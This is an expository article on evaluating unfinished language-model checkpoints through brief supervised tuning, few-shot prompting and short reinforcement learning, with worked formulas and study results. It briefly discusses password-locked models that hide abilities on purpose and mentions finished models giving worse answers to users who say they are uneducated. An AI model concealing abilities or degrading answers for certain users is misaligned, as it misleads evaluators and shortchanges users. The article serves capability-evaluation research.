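# Light fine-tuning of unfinished language models for capability evaluation

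## Why an unfinished model must be tuned before it is tested

Light elicitation tuning is a short period of extra training that lets evaluators measure what an unfinished language model can already do. Large models take months to train, and for most of that time they perform poorly on tests. A half-trained model may have learned the answer to a question but fail to give it, because the developer has not yet trained it to respond to questions. The developer therefore copies the model, briefly trains the copy to give the kind of response the test requires, and tests the copy while the main training run continues unaffected.

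### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A training program feeds the model web pages, books and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

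*No Second Run* (2026), by a team from SII and Xinxu AI, describes 801-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights that was trained on about 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. The team estimates that such a run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), which is why most projects can do only one at full length.

The late part of pretraining is now called mid-training. Developers replace much of the general web text with selected material that contains more code, science and reasoning. At the same time, they lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, until it is close to zero. *ReMiT* (2026) identifies the stage by these two changes. Many developers also use it to lengthen the text that a model can handle at once, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *Midtraining Bridges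 Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Mid-training data often includes text laid out as instructions and responses, so a late checkpoint may be able to handle a test that an earlier one from the same run cannot.

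Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent that a company can release. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the weights from any point before training ends, not necessarily from the mid-training stage. It also differs from a model fully trained on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) took checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run after 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with models from complete runs of those lengths. The checkpoints did worse on general benchmarks and on mathematics. A likely reason is that a complete run lowers the learning rate by the end, while the rate is still high at a checkpoint from the middle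 of a longer run. Some of the abilities a checkpoint fails to show in a test have therefore not developed yet.

Developers test models before training ends because they must decide during training whether to continue the run, who may have access to the weights, and what protections to prepare. Some safety policies call for tests during training for this reason. These tests can suffer from under-elicitation, which means that the result is below what the model could do if evaluators prompted or tuned it better. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer who underestimates a model's potential for harm in this way could make a catastrophic decision about deployment.

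### One question, put to a raw checkpoint

Suppose an evaluator asks an untuned checkpoint which of four gases dissolves most readily in water: oxygen, nitrogen, methane or ammonia. The options are lettered A to D, and the evaluator instructs the checkpoint to end with a line containing the word ANSWER and one letter. Suppose also that the checkpoint has learned that ammonia is far more soluble than the others.

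The checkpoint continues whatever text it is given. In its training text, multiple-choice questions usually appeared in lists, so it may well follow a test question with another question. The grading program then finds no answer and records a zero.

A checkpoint may also give the right letter and then keep writing. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that models learn when to stop during fine-tuning. They also found that the longer outputs of base models often grow more redundant, with less new information in each token. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes models that gave an answer in the proper form and then began to write their own questions. A grader that takes the last letter in the output may then mark the answer to one of those questions instead of the answer to the test question.

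But odd continuations can also come from defects in the training data. During pilot runs for 801-30B-A3B, the team asked a model for a dinner recommendation, and it switched to a stock exercise about whether a sentence makes sense. Given only a heading that announced a new example, it wrote endless division problems. *No Second Run* traces the first behavior to a badly filtered set of questions and the second to synthetic examples with too little variety. The right fix was to repair the data, and an evaluator who tuned these behaviors away would have missed a fault in the main run.

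In a third kind of failure, the checkpoint answers correctly but omits the ANSWER line. For example, it writes that ammonia dissolves best because it forms hydrogen bonds with water, then stops. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports this problem in its own benchmark, where a program that looked for such a line graded 83.5% of the material and under-counted conclusions written in ordinary prose. Tuning would raise the score here even if it only taught the model to write the line, so a fair comparison needs a grader that also accepts prose answers from the untuned model.

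A strict answer format lowers scores more on some tests than on others. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model scored 6% under strict grading and 8.8% under relaxed grading on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The difference is only 2.8 points, so on hard problems like these, most of the shortfall evidently has causes other than answer format.

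Tests of agents are stricter still, because the model has to act, for instance by opening a file or running a command, and a surrounding program (the harness) carries out an action only if the model writes it in exactly the right form. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software repositories. Five of the six repaired nothing, though their post-trained versions repair between 38.8% and 80.6% of the faults. The sixth, from the Qwen 3.5 family, repaired 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. The researchers think its lead more plausibly reflects familiarity with agent-style text than better programming ability.

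They also looked at how the failures happen. When they ended the prompt with a label that announces a tool call, one checkpoint continued in prose 47.9% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it made up the tool's reply or the user's next message, writing a transcript of an agent's work instead of doing the task.

A checkpoint can make valid tool calls and still lack the ability to complete the tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. Between the first and second stages, the share of valid tool calls rose from about 80% to 97%, but after the second stage the model resolved only about 10% of SWE-bench tasks. It resolved 27% after the third stage, which added recordings of agents at work and longer training texts. A low raw score can therefore come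 from trouble using the interface or from a missing skill, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Greenblatt and colleagues give two definitions, which they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Their example is translating single French words into English. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because success would then show only that the model can look words up.

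The raw checkpoint in the chemistry test has the knowledge, but its answers don't show it. This also happens with finished models, some of which gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

Under these definitions, one fair prompt that works is enough to establish that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts can establish that it lacks one, because the next might succeed. If a fair prompt that works exists but the evaluator does not know it, the researchers call the capability hidden from that evaluator. A developer's statement that "this model cannot do it" can therefore only mean that nobody has found a way to make it do so, and the worth of that statement depends on how hard people tried.

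The definition of possession covers abilities that prompting can bring out, and Greenblatt and colleagues state that it excludes those that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Evaluators who tune an unfinished checkpoint use a broader definition, under which a model has an ability if a little training reveals it without supplying it. Tuning data that teaches the French words would supply the ability, as the dictionary does.

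### The recovery fraction

To say how well a round of tuning worked, it helps to have a number. The recovery fraction is the share of the gap between the raw score and some reference score that the tuning closes:

recovery fraction = (tuned score − raw score) / (reference score − raw score)

In a hypothetical case, a raw checkpoint scores 12% on a test, its tuned copy scores 41%, and the finished model scores 53% months later. Tuning gained 29 of the 41 points between the raw checkpoint and the finished model, or about 71%.

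The trouble is the phrase "months later". While the run is under way, the developer has the 12 and the 41, and the 53 does not exist. Had the finished model reached 70%, the very same tuning would have recovered 29 points out of 58, or exactly half. During the run a developer can only guess at the reference, perhaps from an earlier model of the same family, and the fraction is no better than the guess. (Experiments with password-locked models, in which researchers hide an ability on purpose and so know its size, get round this.)

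Even after tuning, the score needs careful interpretation. The finished model has had more pretraining than the checkpoint, as well as full post-training, so the 12-point gap that remains after tuning in the example includes both ability the checkpoint had but tuning didn't bring out and ability the model gained later. The finished model's score, used as the reference, also depends on the test set-up. For the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2%, while Qin and colleagues measured 49.4% with a harness called SWE-agent. Dividing a raw score from one set-up by a reference score from the other would give a nearly meaningless fraction.

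### Prompting without any change to the weights

Few-shot prompting is an alternative to tuning that takes less work. The evaluator puts a few solved examples before the real question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This suits a base model well because pretraining trains it to continue patterns. After three solved chemistry questions that each end with an ANSWER line, the model will probably write one for the fourth too, and the evaluator can cut off whatever follows it.

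Qin and colleagues applied the idea to agents. They start each task with the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's recorded run, after checking that these steps do not give away the solution, and the base model continues from there. If it repeats itself or submits before it has edited anything, it gets one hint. With this setup and SWE-agent, six base models scored between 7.1% and 37.7% on SWE-bench Verified without any tuning. Scores depended heavily on the format of the interaction. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% when the interaction was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% with the same weights when it was in a looser mixture of two common markup styles.

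That result is evidence against any claim that an untuned model cannot take such a test. The researchers also reasonably object that tuning takes extra work at every checkpoint and changes the model being evaluated.

Still, prompting fails to bring out much of what a base model can do. The strongest base model in that comparison, MiMo-V2.5, scored 37.7%, against 74% for its post-trained version. It ended about a third of its attempts without changing the code, while the post-trained model did so in under 2%. The two had different set-ups, and post-training surely added skill as well as good habits, so the gap does not cleanly measure hidden ability. Prompted scores also depend on the method. *No Second Run* reports quite different results on the same benchmark when the prompt includes solved examples, when it does not, and when the grader reads the probabilities that the model assigns. On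 one programming test, the best method changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The team takes the highest score each time. Because the scores are noisy, this will tend to overestimate the model's ability a little, though for a safety estimate that is less worrying than underestimating it.

The better argument for tuning comes from the same team's scores over the course of training. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average score of the untuned checkpoints stayed near 61, which could have suggested that the model had stopped improving. After identical tuning on a small set of examples, the average rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the same stretch. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the untuned average again stayed roughly flat, while the tuned average rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The tuned and untuned averages come from different sets of benchmarks, so only their trends can be compared. The team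 also did not repeat the tuning with different random seeds, so the smaller rise is rather weak evidence. The tuning set held 6.3 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with the 11.8 trillion used in training but easily enough to teach the model things as well as reveal what it already knew.

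## Supervised tuning on a small set of demonstrations

A developer can test a checkpoint using far fewer than 6.3 billion tokens of tuning data. With SFT, about a thousand good examples can turn a base model into one that answers questions and then stops. But a mistake at any step of the tuning can lower or raise the score, making the model look less or more capable than it is.

### The procedure, and what can go wrong

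The evaluator starts by collecting prompts and good responses. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform response style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. In a trial with a smaller model, similar filtering raised average response quality by half a point on a six-point scale.

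Poor demonstrations can pull a capable model down to their own level, because the model learns to imitate them. Demonstrations that contain facts the checkpoint lacks can teach it those facts. Refusals are a problem too. The LIMA set included 13 responses that partly or fully declined a harmful request, which is sensible for an assistant but would lower the score on a test of dangerous knowledge. (Leaving refusals out may not be enough if the checkpoint already refuses.)

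Next, the evaluator puts every example into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the response begins. Zhou and colleagues added a new marker for the end of a turn, because the model might have learned other meanings for the existing end-of-text marker during pretraining. If the test uses a different template from the tuning, the checkpoint may go back to continuing text. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned one copy of each instruction-tuned model with the template and one without, and kept whichever did better on validation data.

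Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. In pretraining every token counts towards it, but in SFT evaluators usually count only the response:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to it given all earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for the rest, and N is the number of response tokens. The model still receives the prompt as input, but it is not trained to generate prompts.

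Suppose the question about the four gases takes 60 tokens and its answer takes 10. If the loss counted every token, most of the training would go into predicting exam questions, the habit the evaluator wants to break. The loss must also include the end-of-turn marker, or the model will not learn to stop. If a batch contains one response of 1,000 tokens and one of 10, the short one makes up only about 1% of the tokens in the loss, so a few long essays can outweigh the examples that show the ANSWER line.

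The evaluator must also decide which weights may change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α sets the strength of the addition. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Zhang and colleagues used rank 8 with α = 32. LoRA suits an evaluator who wants several tuned versions of one checkpoint, since each version needs only its own small matrices. But a small adapter may not adapt the model fully, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for inconsistencies that remained in their results.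 If an adapter leaves out the table of token vectors, a newly added end-of-turn marker also keeps its random starting vector.

The learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the examples) determine how far the weights move. The LIMA run had 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples, or roughly 470 updates, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. Zhang and colleagues ran five epochs at each of three rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Too high a rate can damage what the checkpoint has learned, and too low a rate leaves its earlier behavior in place. Both produce a poor score, so a single failed run is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

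Some of the gain from tuning a mid-run checkpoint may come from the lower learning rate and not from the demonstrations. An evaluator can estimate how much by training a second copy on ordinary pretraining text, with the same number of updates and the same learning rates.

Tuning for too long makes the model memorize the examples, so the evaluator saves several copies during training and chooses one using held-out data. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, did not correlate with the quality of their model's answers, so they chose a copy by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. Picking the best of many copies on the test would inflate the score, so the held-out prompts need to be separate from it. Some leakage is still hard to avoid. Separate groups wrote LIMA's training and test prompts, but Zhou and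 colleagues admit that the groups had been in close contact beforehand and shared some assumptions.

After tuning, the evaluator runs the test with the template used in tuning, stops each response at the end-of-turn marker, and scores the raw checkpoint with the same grader. When tuning did not improve the score, Zhang and colleagues reported the untuned score. That makes sense for estimating ability, since only one version of the model needs to succeed, but it hides any harm from tuning.

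### Why a thousand examples can be enough

Before tuning, the checkpoint could already write a reply such as "ammonia, ANSWER: D", among many other continuations. Tuning only has to make such replies more likely than another exam question. The same change helps with questions on every subject, so all the examples push the weights in a similar direction.

Zhou and colleagues generalized this as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. As evidence, they had people compare LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. People preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL. LIMA, tuned on 1,000 examples, also beat a model of the same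 size tuned on 52,000. But the prompts asked for things like parenting advice and travel plans, where people judge answers partly on style, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 examples bring out all of a model's skill at programming or chemistry.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the token choices of a post-trained model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with those of its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same text up to that point and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The models disagreed mostly on tokens related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

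These percentages probably make the two models look more alike than they are. Much of any text is easy to predict from its beginning, which the chat model always supplied here. A single different token can also decide whether a proof or a shell command works. Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three fixed examples in a careful, friendly style before each question. With it, strong base models matched or beat their post-trained versions on a set of 1,000 instructions. URIAL is an easy way to check any tuned result, because if the tuned copy scores below the prompted checkpoint, the tuning clearly went badly.

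### Newer tests of the hypothesis

Terms like "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to settle the matter. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA adapter, and all three can be compared by their length in bits. The researchers use the model's own predictions to compress the prompts and examples. Text that the model predicts well takes few bits, so the compressed length reflects how much the text adds. The hypothesis holds if short programs are enough for many tasks that would be hard without the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

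Most of the experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of training, so the results are directly relevant to unfinished models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned checkpoints scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

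Raghavendra and colleagues objected in 2024 that scores keep rising as the tuning set grows, which should not happen if tuning only teaches format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the observation but attribute it to how high a score is required, since the last few points on a task can take far more information than the first fifty. In their own data, the pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, needed a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the whole model, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8% and gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The researchers acknowledge that part of this contrast may arise because the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

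*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge more narrowly, as only what a model can gain from training its output layer alone. By that definition, school mathematics requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and that knowledge can be easy to use even if a single layer cannot extract it. Under either definition, an evaluator who tunes only the output layer will probably underestimate what the checkpoint can do.

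*Represented but misread* (2026) compares models' internal information about a text with their judgments of it. Post-training left the representation of the text largely intact but changed how the models used it. This change involved weights in early layers and affected the quality of the judgments, not only their format. In some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, post-training reduced how much of the information was available at the point of answering. More training can therefore make a model worse at using the information it represents, which is another reason to keep the raw score alongside the tuned one.

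### What the tuning data allow one to conclude

The same rise in score can mean different things depending on the examples. Suppose the evaluator tunes the checkpoint on general instructions, such as requests for recipes, letters and travel plans, and then asks about the four gases. If the tuned copy picks ammonia and does well across many other chemistry questions, the knowledge almost certainly came from pretraining. A failure shows much less, because the copy has had no practice with lettered options or the ANSWER line. Tuning on general examples does carry over somewhat to new kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 test prompts unlike anything in LIMA's training set and rated 45% of the responses excellent, close to the 50% in their main sample, though 20 prompts is a very small sample.

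Demonstrations in the test's format make a low score more informative, because the format is less likely to have caused it. For a chemistry test, the evaluator might use history questions with options A to D and a final ANSWER line. A high chemistry score would still point to knowledge from pretraining, since the demonstrations teach no chemistry. The correct answers should be spread evenly over the four letters, or the tuning may teach the model to prefer one of them. For an agent test, the demonstrations could be recordings of trivial tasks that show how to open a file and submit a change, but not how to find a difficult fault.

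If the examples come from the tested task itself, here other questions about solubility, a high score shows what the checkpoint can do after training on that task, and the training may have added some of that ability. Even newly added ability matters for safety, because a person who obtained the weights could train the model the same way. Low scores are more useful, because a checkpoint that still does badly after plenty of competent training on the task probably lacks the ability, at least for anyone with a similar budget. Experiments with password-locked models can test how reliable this conclusion is.

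In practice, the categories overlap. A large set of multiple-choice questions from other exams teaches the format, but it also contains facts, some of which may help on the test.

### Training on the test task

Many developers now mix instruction-style text into pretraining, which also gives a model practice for tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this training on the test task. It differs from data leakage, in which a model is trained on the actual test questions. A model trained on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers will do better on a test in that format even if every question is new to it.

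To measure the effect, they took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They split them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = a · max(0, log C − c) + g · N + r + error

C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so g is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

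The team then tuned every model in the same way for three epochs. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After tuning, the newer models' lead was small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Older models gained far more, and many that had been at chance level improved by ten points or more.

So much practice might wipe out every difference between models, including real ones, and two further experiments address this concern. In the first, the team tuned a copy of each older model for a single epoch. The tuned copies led the untuned ones by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones, and tuning both groups again removed the lead, so practice alone could have produced the pattern. The second experiment changed the test format instead of the models. In a cloze test, the grader compares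 the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer, rather than asking for a letter. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use this format, newer models had no significant lead until the team rewrote the questions with lettered options. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the team removed the letters.

That is good evidence that newer models were better at lettered questions but did not know much more. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, which has no cloze version in the study. Instruction data in pretraining may have taught newer models some real mathematics, and an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should count that as ability.

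The same problem can arise within a single training run when raw scores jump at the start of mid-training. An evaluator can tune the checkpoints from before and after the jump on the same set of format examples and see how much of the difference remains.

Tuning also made the scores of weaker models more informative. Untuned models scored near chance on MMLU below about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model. After tuning on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia's 410-million-weight model. These were separate models, not checkpoints from one run, but the results are a strong reason not to assume that an untuned model lacks knowledge because it scores at chance.

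### Tuning every model before comparing them

In a study first released in July 2025, Zhang and colleagues turned this correction into a general method. They tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion weights separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, then tested each of the 1,464 tuned models on the matching benchmark. To check whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, they used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, that means two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

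For base models, the ranking by perplexity on recent text before any tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the consistent rankings reflect something already in the models rather than an effect of the tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for choosing between checkpoints during pretraining, among other uses. It is well suited to that, but a safety evaluation usually has to establish how capable a model is, and models can be ranked correctly even when all their scores are too low. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice tests, which are very different from the long tasks that agents perform. The team excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with tuning, which may make the method look slightly more reliable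 than it is.

The main practical limit of supervised tuning is that many benchmarks no longer come with training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, which needs no supervised training set. This method made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, agree much more closely. It also gave more stable results than SFT on a reasoning benchmark.

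## Brief reinforcement learning when good demonstrations are missing

Many tests have no good demonstrations, perhaps because the tasks are new or because one solution would take an expert days to produce. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations because it trains the checkpoint on its own attempts. The evaluator supplies only a set of problems and a way to score the attempts. Since training includes no outside solutions, the model can't copy an ability from them or get worse by imitating poor ones.

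### Attempt, score, adjust

In each training step, the checkpoint attempts a batch of problems, often 8 or 16 times each. It samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differ. A grader gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

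A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, Aᵢ is that attempt's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

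GRPO also limits how far one step can move the model. For each token it computes ρ, the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Training then maximizes the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

With ε = 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering a bad token's below 0.8 times. Many recipes also penalize drift from the starting model.

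*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL post-training, recommends using a program as the grader wherever the task allows it. A program gives the same output the same score every time and takes almost no compute. A learned reward model only approximates good judgment, and training can push the model toward outputs that it wrongly scores highly. Most open-ended tasks, such as persuasive writing, lack a checkable answer, so RL is harder to use for them.

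Even a program that checks answers reliably can reward lucky guesses. On the question about the four gases, a checkpoint with no skill in chemistry guesses correctly a quarter of the time. RL would still train it to write the ANSWER line, but problems with numerical answers, or programming tasks with thorough tests, give a much better signal about skill.

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then also 0 (programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero), so the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the hardest problems therefore give the least training signal. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no signal. *Scaling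 Up RL* (2025), by a team at NVIDIA, discards both kinds of group.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups are useful, so the evaluator can expect roughly 149 useful groups from 1,000 problems. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 0.16% are useful, and the evaluator can expect only one or two.

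A short SFT phase before RL can make rewards frequent enough for RL to learn from. Suppose a checkpoint reasons correctly in 1% of its attempts but puts its answer in the required form only 1% of the time. If the two are independent, it earns a reward in 0.01% of attempts. Some demonstrations of the format, with no help on the problems themselves, could raise that rate to nearly 1%.

RL can also start directly from a base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics models trained this way. The programming and visual reasoning models it studied started from instruction-tuned versions, as in most open projects, because RL on a raw base model tends to be unstable and less effective for those tasks.

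Partial credit is another way to get a training signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs that the code is correct. The untuned model had an average reward of 0.022 on validation problems, even though the grader gave some credit for programs that built but failed verification. The reward rose quickly with training, but this did not by itself show better verification ability, because a model can earn more partial credit without writing more programs that pass verification.

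RL elicitation also assumes that the model explores in earnest, because training can reinforce only what the model actually tries.

### Whether RL adds ability or brings it out

An evaluator would like brief RL to reveal what the checkpoint can do without teaching it much. Yue and colleagues tested whether RL works this way by using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. From n attempts of which c are correct, the usual estimate is

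pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%.

If RL adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries. To test this, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes and a Llama model with their RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same prompt for both and no solved examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%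 to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell.

With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a lucky guess there has almost no chance of passing all the tests. This is good evidence that the RL runs they studied mostly made existing solutions more frequent, while losing some rare ones.

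It also means a single-attempt score after RL can be far below what the checkpoint can do. Yue and colleagues trained with six RL algorithms, and for each one, the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An evaluator with an automatic grader should also report pass@k for the raw checkpoint, because anyone who can check answers easily can benefit from a solution that appears once in 256 attempts.

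Other researchers report that longer RL adds ability. *Scaling Up RL* describes training a model with only 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems. The model's pass@1 score rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems in more attempts. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which long, carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve.

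Their own experiment used five models and compared plain RL with RL that included some teaching. In each of the three rounds with teaching, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL. Plain RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points relative to the starting models, while RL with teaching raised it by 9.8. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. For evaluators, this means that even a tiny SFT phase before RL can teach a model a good deal if the demonstrations contain solutions to hard problems.

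*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the gain from RL comes from individual token choices. RL had raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually did, was enough on its own to raise the score to 13.2%.

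So the base model could do most of the work once something steered it at a few points. But when the researchers inserted the base model's own most probable token at each disagreement, after the same opening word, the score reached only 14.7%. They also tried a sampling method that favors whole responses to which the base model already assigns high probability, and it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. RL evidently does more than make a model favor answers that were already probable, and knowing which step to take next may be a real part of mathematical skill.

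On balance, the evidence suggests that a short run of plain RL adds few solutions that the checkpoint could not already produce in a few hundred attempts. The dispute over longer runs matters more for predicting the finished model. But most of these experiments concern mathematics, and results may differ for long agent tasks.

### Training on one example

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, it may need very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, with 1,024 attempts in each step. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

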